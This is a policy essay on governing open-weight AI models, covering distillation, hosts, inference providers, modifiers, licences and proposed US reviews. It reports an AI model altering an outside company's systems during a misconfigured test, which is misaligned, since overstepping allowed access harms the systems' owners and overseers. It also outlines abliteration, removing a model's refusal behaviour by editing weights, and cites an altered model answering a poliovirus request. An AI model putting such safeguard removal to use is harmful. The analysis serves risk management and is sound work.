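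The Decoder links Kimi K3's weak hacking results to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, of distilling an Anthropic model. Closed models usually refuse to write attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn far more about ordinary programming than about hacking. This fits the July results, but Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking skills. Developers can also build those skills in other ways. Zhipu, for example, improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

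Open-weight developers can also slow the rise themselves. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, which adds about half a month to *L*. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model might have done better without the cut, but it still performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so the cut did not keep it far behind the closed frontier.

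### Can closed developers slow open ones?

Closed developers can probably slow open ones somewhat by withholding their models, because models are much harder to copy when outsiders can't use them. The simple calculation leaves out this effect because it treats *L* as fixed.

Let *R* be the number of months an open-weight developer needs to match a capability through its own research, and *C* the number it needs once it can study the closed model's answers. If the closed developer withholds its model for *D* months, the open version arrives after *R* months or *D* + *C* months, whichever is sooner. Suppose *R* is 9 and *C* is 6. If the closed developer releases its model at once, an open model matches it after six months. If it waits a year, copying could not produce a match until month 18, so the open developer matches it through its own research in month 9, three months later than if the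 closed model had been released at once.

AISI measured the gap mostly with closed models that people could already use, so its estimate of four to seven months may include the benefit of copying. If so, restraint would protect the public for longer than the simple calculation suggests. If copying makes little difference, *R* roughly equals *L* and the simple calculation is right.

Withholding Mythos Preview does not seem to have slowed open developers much. Few people outside Project Glasswing could use it, yet Zhipu had a model with similar strengths, GLM-5.3, about five months later, a lag well within the usual range. This is only rough evidence, because GLM-5.3 did not equal Mythos Preview in every respect and Zhipu could have learned from other strong closed models in the meantime.

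Restraint can also encourage open-weight developers. When Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, it showed competitors that the capability was possible and worth pursuing. And if the best closed model is unavailable, the developer of the best open model can win customers who would otherwise have paid for the closed one.

A closed developer acting alone can't do much to slow open models, because competitors still sell similar systems that others can study. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withheld the same dangerous capability, open-weight developers would have no comparable model to copy and would have to rely on their own research.

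## Can duties be placed on those who host, run and modify open models?

Governments and agreements can place useful duties on hosts and inference providers, because these are mostly well-known companies that control their own servers. The same duties have little effect on someone who already has a copy of the weights and a machine that can run it. Most use of the largest open models probably still passes through companies, so duties on them could reduce casual misuse, but they would do much less to stop a skilled group that wants to avoid detection.

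### Where Muse Spark Open went

According to Meta, people could download Muse Spark Open on release day from Hugging Face or from the cloud model catalogues of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They could also buy access from Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter or Together AI. Nebius is Dutch and the other six are American. OpenRouter mostly passes its customers' requests on to other inference providers.

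Meta's example of a private machine is a pair of Apple Mac Studio desktops, each with up to 512 GB of memory. The model's 816 billion weights are too big for the pair at two bytes each, but they fit when compressed to one byte each, which takes 816 GB. Unsloth has posted a version that uses roughly half a byte per weight, or somewhat more than 400 GB, which might fit on a single desktop.

The desktops are slow compared with a data centre. To write each fragment of text, they must read all 42 billion active weights from memory, which delivers 1.2 trillion bytes a second. If the two machines take turns and each weight takes up one byte, they can write at most about 29 fragments a second (1.2 × 10^12 ÷ 4.2 × 10^10), or 2.5 million a day. The UK AI Security Institute allowed the same number for a single attempt at one of its short hacking tasks, so the pair could make about one such attempt a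 day. They could make more if much of the text was input, which a model reads faster than it writes.

| Who handles the model | Example | Can they see requests? | What can they refuse or remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Hugging Face | No | Uploads, downloads and the files on its own site |
| Inference provider | Together AI | Yes | Requests, accounts and the model on its own service |
| Router | OpenRouter | Yes, as they pass through | Accounts and its listing of the model |
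| Cloud company that rents out servers | Amazon | Not normally | The customer's account |
| Modifier | Unsloth | No | Its own version |
| Private user | The owner of two Mac Studios | Only their own | Only their own copy |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can appear in several rows. When a bank runs the model on a server rented from Amazon, Amazon knows who the customer is and what hardware the bank uses, but doesn't normally read the requests.

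### Hosts

A host can reject a model, set conditions for downloading it or delete it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, although existing copies remain usable.

Hugging Face has used this power sparingly. It removed one model its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. But Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were still there on 11 November, two days after the company signed the Paris Call, which recognises abliteration as a risk but doesn't oblige hosts to remove abliterated models. Stokel-Walker questions whether Hugging Face is following its own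 content policy.

A small team could review 6,500 models, and the labels make them easy to find. But deleting everything with a certain label would be a poor rule, because uploaders would change the label. Many of these models are probably too weak to be dangerous, and safety researchers need some of them to study how models behave without refusals. A host could start by restricting access to altered versions of the strongest models and letting researchers apply for it.

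People can use image models to make abusive sexual images when hosts do little to prevent it. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of the tools in an evidently larger sample had any moderation. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

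Models removed from one site also tend to end up elsewhere. In June 2022 Hugging Face cut off access to GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 such models on Hugging Face.

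Hosts could reduce this by sharing a list of the models they remove and checking the hash of each new upload against it, much as websites already do for known images of child abuse. This would easily catch exact copies, but compressed versions like Unsloth's have a different hash even though they behave almost identically. To catch those, hosts would also need to recognise a model's origin from its weights or behaviour, which Casper and colleagues list as an open technical problem.

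#### Gated downloads

Mixpeek, a company that sells search tools for video and images, describes Muse Spark Open as gated on Hugging Face. Users there must log in, share their contact details with the developer and accept its terms before they can download a gated model. The developer can approve requests automatically or one by one.

A gate gives Meta a list of people it can warn if someone finds a dangerous capability after release. But an email address doesn't prove who someone is, and the gate covers only Meta's own page. Anyone who has downloaded the model can post another copy, which has a gate only if the uploader adds one. A host could close this gap by applying the original developer's gate to every version of the model on its site.

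#### What the law already requires of hosts

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts must give people a way to report illegal content and deal with the reports. This duty does little about a model that is good at hacking, because no law makes such a model illegal in itself. Legislators can create a narrower offence. A British bill introduced in February 2025 would criminalise possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce child sexual abuse images. This approach works for a model with one harmful purpose, but is much harder to apply to a general model that can be used to either repair or attack a hospital's software.

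### Inference providers

Inference providers can do most of what a closed developer can. They can check who their customers are, filter requests, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. A provider that added guardrails like those Concordia AI tested on DeepSeek V4 Pro could restore much of the protection that a downloaded model lacks.

Competition discourages hosting providers from filtering requests. If Together AI blocks a request to Muse Spark Open, the customer can try Fireworks AI, which sells the same model, whereas a customer blocked by OpenAI can't buy the same model elsewhere. A provider that spends money on filters may therefore lose business without preventing much harm, unless its competitors do the same.

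Some providers also promise not to store customers' prompts, which attracts companies with confidential data. These providers can still filter each request as it arrives, but may miss an attacker who splits a harmful task into many innocent-looking requests. Routers such as OpenRouter make it harder to check customers, because the company running the model may know only that a request came from the router. An agreement would have to specify which of these two companies checks the customer's identity, since each may otherwise assume that the other has done it.

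Strict filters can also hurt defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 during an attack after a closed commercial model refused to help. If every inference provider had copied the closed model's filter, Hugging Face would have had to run GLM-5.2 itself or do without it. Giving verified security teams wider access would make more sense than blocking the same requests for everyone.

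None of the seven companies that offered Muse Spark Open at launch signed the Seoul commitments or the White House pact of September 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed safety pledges, but mainly as developers of their own models.

There are partial precedents for a shared commitment. In April 2024 Civitai joined Google, Meta, Mistral and other companies in committing to child-safety principles organised by the American nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human, which cover hosting as well as development. Earlier that year, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers train large models. The department does not seem to have finalised the rule, which concerned training, and the government would have learned little from it about people who only run a model.

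An agreement for inference providers could ask them to:

- verify the identity of customers who send large volumes of requests to the most capable models;
- filter requests about serious cyberattacks and biological weapons, with an exception for verified defenders;
- respond within a fixed time when a developer or government testing body reports a dangerous capability;
- tell the developer about serious misuse, which would also give an open-weight developer more to report under its own pledges.

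All of this can be done with existing methods. The identity checks would be the most expensive part for small providers, which is a good reason to limit them to heavy users of strong models.

### People who modify models

The EU has the clearest rule on when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

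Anyone whose changes to an ordinary model reach the limit has to document only those changes. For a model with systemic risk, they also take on the testing, security and incident-reporting duties. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the limit at first.

At six operations per active parameter for each fragment of text, Muse Spark Open would reach the limit after 3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 4.2 × 10^10), or about 13 trillion, fragments of further training. The longest attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used 300 million fragments. That much training on Muse Spark Open would take 7.6 × 10^19 operations, about 1/44,000 of the limit. With chips that do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour, it would cost about $100, while reaching the limit would cost about $4.6 million. Real costs for such a large model would probably be several times higher, but the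 ratio would be similar.

Some people modify a model without training it. In abliteration, they give the model harmful and harmless requests, compare the resulting activity inside it to find the pattern that goes with refusal, and edit the weights to suppress that pattern. A rule based on training compute doesn't cover abliteration. It doesn't cover Unsloth's compression either, but that is much less of a concern because it isn't meant to remove safeguards.

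The EU's limit is reasonable for deciding who has effectively built a new model. It spares thousands of small companies the paperwork when they adapt a model to answer customers' questions or summarise contracts. But it is unlikely to cover someone who wants to make a model more dangerous.

Under California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, a modifier would have become responsible for a covered model after fine-tuning it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Below those thresholds, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for modified versions. This would have given developers a strong reason to test how easily others could misuse their weights, but supporters of open models objected that no developer can foresee everything others will do with its model.

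A better rule for modifiers would depend on what they change and whether they share the result. Someone who knowingly removes the safeguards from a highly capable model and posts it publicly could be liable however little computing power they used. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), MacCarthy, a technology-policy scholar at Georgetown University, gives an example of such a model. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked.

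Ordinary modifiers could have a lighter duty. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its safety training, so a host could offer an automatic test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests and show the result on the model's page. The host could run this test more cheaply than thousands of uploaders could if each ran their own. Anonymous uploaders would still be hard to punish, but the host could remove their models.

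### What licences can do

In principle, a licence applies wherever the weights go. Meta and DeepSeek have made opposite choices about how many conditions to include in theirs.

| | Muse Spark Open (Muse Model License) | DeepSeek's MIT releases |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses | An acceptable use policy applies, and military and critical infrastructure uses are off-limits | No restriction |
| Selling access | Large sellers need a separate agreement | Anyone may do it |
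| Label on products | Required | Not required, though the copyright and licence notice must stay with copies |
| Outputs and modified versions | Covered by the licence | No restriction on use |

Accounts of Meta's revenue limit differ. Lambert puts it at $20 million a month across a company's entire business. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that it applies only to companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months. If Riley is right, the limit is twelve times lower than Lambert's figure, but a manufacturer of any size could adapt the model or put it in its own software for free.

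The limit could matter for safety because it brings the larger providers into a contract with Meta. Meta could use the contract to require them to filter dangerous requests, report misuse or suspend the model after a warning. The contracts aren't public, and there is no sign that Meta has added such terms. DeepSeek can't require anything similar from companies that run its MIT-licensed releases. It could ask for their help, but the license only requires them to keep the copyright and license notice.

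Use restrictions are weaker, and they can deter legitimate users. An electricity company with cautious lawyers may decide that the ban on critical infrastructure uses prevents it from using Muse Spark Open to check its control software, while someone planning to attack the company will ignore the ban. Meta could fix this with an exception for defensive work.

Many developers don't try to restrict use at all. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) lists models without an acceptable use policy, several of them under MIT or Apache licences. The documentation for one of these models advises against using it with people "without further guardrails and user consent", but this is not a legal condition.

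#### Enforcement

No developer seems to have taken anyone to court for breaking an open-weight model's use policy, and Lambert describes Meta's new licence as unproven in court. The few known cases concern copying or commercial credit:

- In March 2023, after its first LLaMA model leaked, Meta had GitHub take down a program that downloaded the weights. The weights themselves remained on file-sharing networks.
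- In 2024, reports emerged that Chinese researchers with military links had used a Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised, but had no practical way to stop it.
- In March 2026, users discovered that the coding company Cursor had built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it at launch. Moonshot then said that Cursor had permission through a commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI.

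Licences seem to work best in cases like Cursor's, where a well-known company had a reputation to protect, its supplier had a contract with Moonshot, and outsiders could recognise the model. Özcan and colleagues conclude from the military case that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than legal restrictions. That seems right for anyone who hides what they are doing.

It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because a computer calculates them. If it doesn't, a developer may be able to enforce its licence only as a contract, against people who agreed to it. A gated download helps to prove that someone agreed, but a person who got a copy from someone else may never have agreed.

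### Should American safety reviews cover open models?

In August 2026, MacCarthy made the fullest case for regulating hosts and cloud companies by law. The Trump administration had started a voluntary programme to review new models' risks, which apparently left out open-weight models. MacCarthy wants every developer to reduce its model's risks to an acceptable level before release, and the government to ban models that fail the review. He opposes a general ban on open models.

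He points to Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test that the testing company had misconfigured. Meta was then preparing to publish the weights of the next version. He argues that it would make no sense to test that version less strictly just because anyone could download it. This part of his argument is hard to dispute, and it doesn't require any power over hosts, because the review would happen before release.

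The ban is more difficult. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users. He replies that people who want a banned model would still need a site like Hugging Face to download it or a cloud company like Amazon to run it, and that both are subject to American law. He expects a ban to push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid them. He notes that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material, although some criminals still obtain them.

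American law can even affect many users of Chinese models this way. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, a company based in New York. If Hugging Face removed a Chinese model, many users would have to get it elsewhere.

But MacCarthy overstates how much people depend on these services. The first LLaMA model spread through file-sharing networks without Hugging Face, and Alibaba runs its own large hosting site, ModelScope, in China. The two Mac Studios show that someone can run a strong model without a cloud company. MacCarthy accepts that servers and companies outside American jurisdiction are the main enforcement problem. He proposes cooperating with China on a few narrow risks, with access to the American market as leverage.

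His comparison with other banned goods works better for common crimes than for catastrophic ones. A gun ban can save many lives even if some criminals stay armed. But if a model could help a small group start a pandemic, a single group with a private copy might be enough to cause one. For that kind of danger, banning a model after its weights are published is a poor substitute for withholding them.

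A review could also be expensive for people who pose little risk. A university laboratory that publishes a small model shouldn't have to pay for the same tests as Meta. Hosts that fear penalties might also be too quick to remove models that are useful for research. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Lawmakers could limit both problems by requiring the review only for models above a certain capability and by protecting hosts that follow its outcome from penalties.

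The effect on the balance of power is harder to fix. Three of the four sites that first offered Muse Spark Open belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell closed models that compete with open ones. The fourth, Hugging Face, is being taken over by Nvidia, which publishes its own Nemotron models and sells most of the chips that other models run on. If these companies decided which models were too dangerous to distribute, they could also keep out competitors. An independent body should therefore make those decisions, publish its reasons and hear appeals, and the hosts should only carry the decisions out.

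### How much use could these duties reach?

Nobody publishes reliable figures for how much use of open models is hosted and how much is private. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, but download counts are a poor guide to this split. A server may download the same files each time it starts, while one download by an inference provider can serve thousands of people.

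For the largest models, a rough estimate can be made from the hardware needed to match the traffic of an intermediary such as OpenRouter. OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion fragments of text a year by mid-2025, and open-weight models accounted for about a third of its traffic by the end of that year, according to a study it published with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The open-weight share is therefore about 90 billion fragments a day. A pair of Mac Studios running day and night produces 2.5 million, so it would take some 36,000 pairs to produce as much. The true number could be several times lower, because most of that traffic was text sent to the models, not text they wrote. But OpenRouter is only one intermediary, and its traffic has probably grown a great deal since then.

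Most text from the largest open models therefore probably comes from data centres. Inference providers, which can read requests, generate some of it. Some also comes from companies that run the weights themselves on servers they own or rent, where a cloud company can at most identify the customer. Small models can run on an ordinary laptop, so private use could easily account for most of their text, and duties on providers would miss it.

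The share of misuse that these duties could prevent is smaller than the share of use they cover, because people with something to hide can move. If *p* is the share of would-be attackers who use cooperating providers, *d* the share of those whom the providers detect and block, and *m* the share of the blocked who continue elsewhere, the duties stop

*p* × *d* × (1 − *m*)

of all would-be attackers. Suppose that 80% use cooperating providers, the providers block 60% of those, and half of the blocked attackers switch to a private machine or an offshore service. The result is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. These numbers are invented, but the last term matters most for a determined group. If nearly all such attackers would move, the duties stop almost none of them, however good the filters are.

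Stopping a quarter of attackers would be worthwhile against ordinary cybercrime, where each prevented attack spares a victim. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre partly attributes the recent rise in attacks to cheap open models, so even small obstacles to using them could help. Investigators would also have more evidence, because a provider's records can link an attack to a paying customer, while an attacker who runs a model on a private machine leaves no such record with anyone else.
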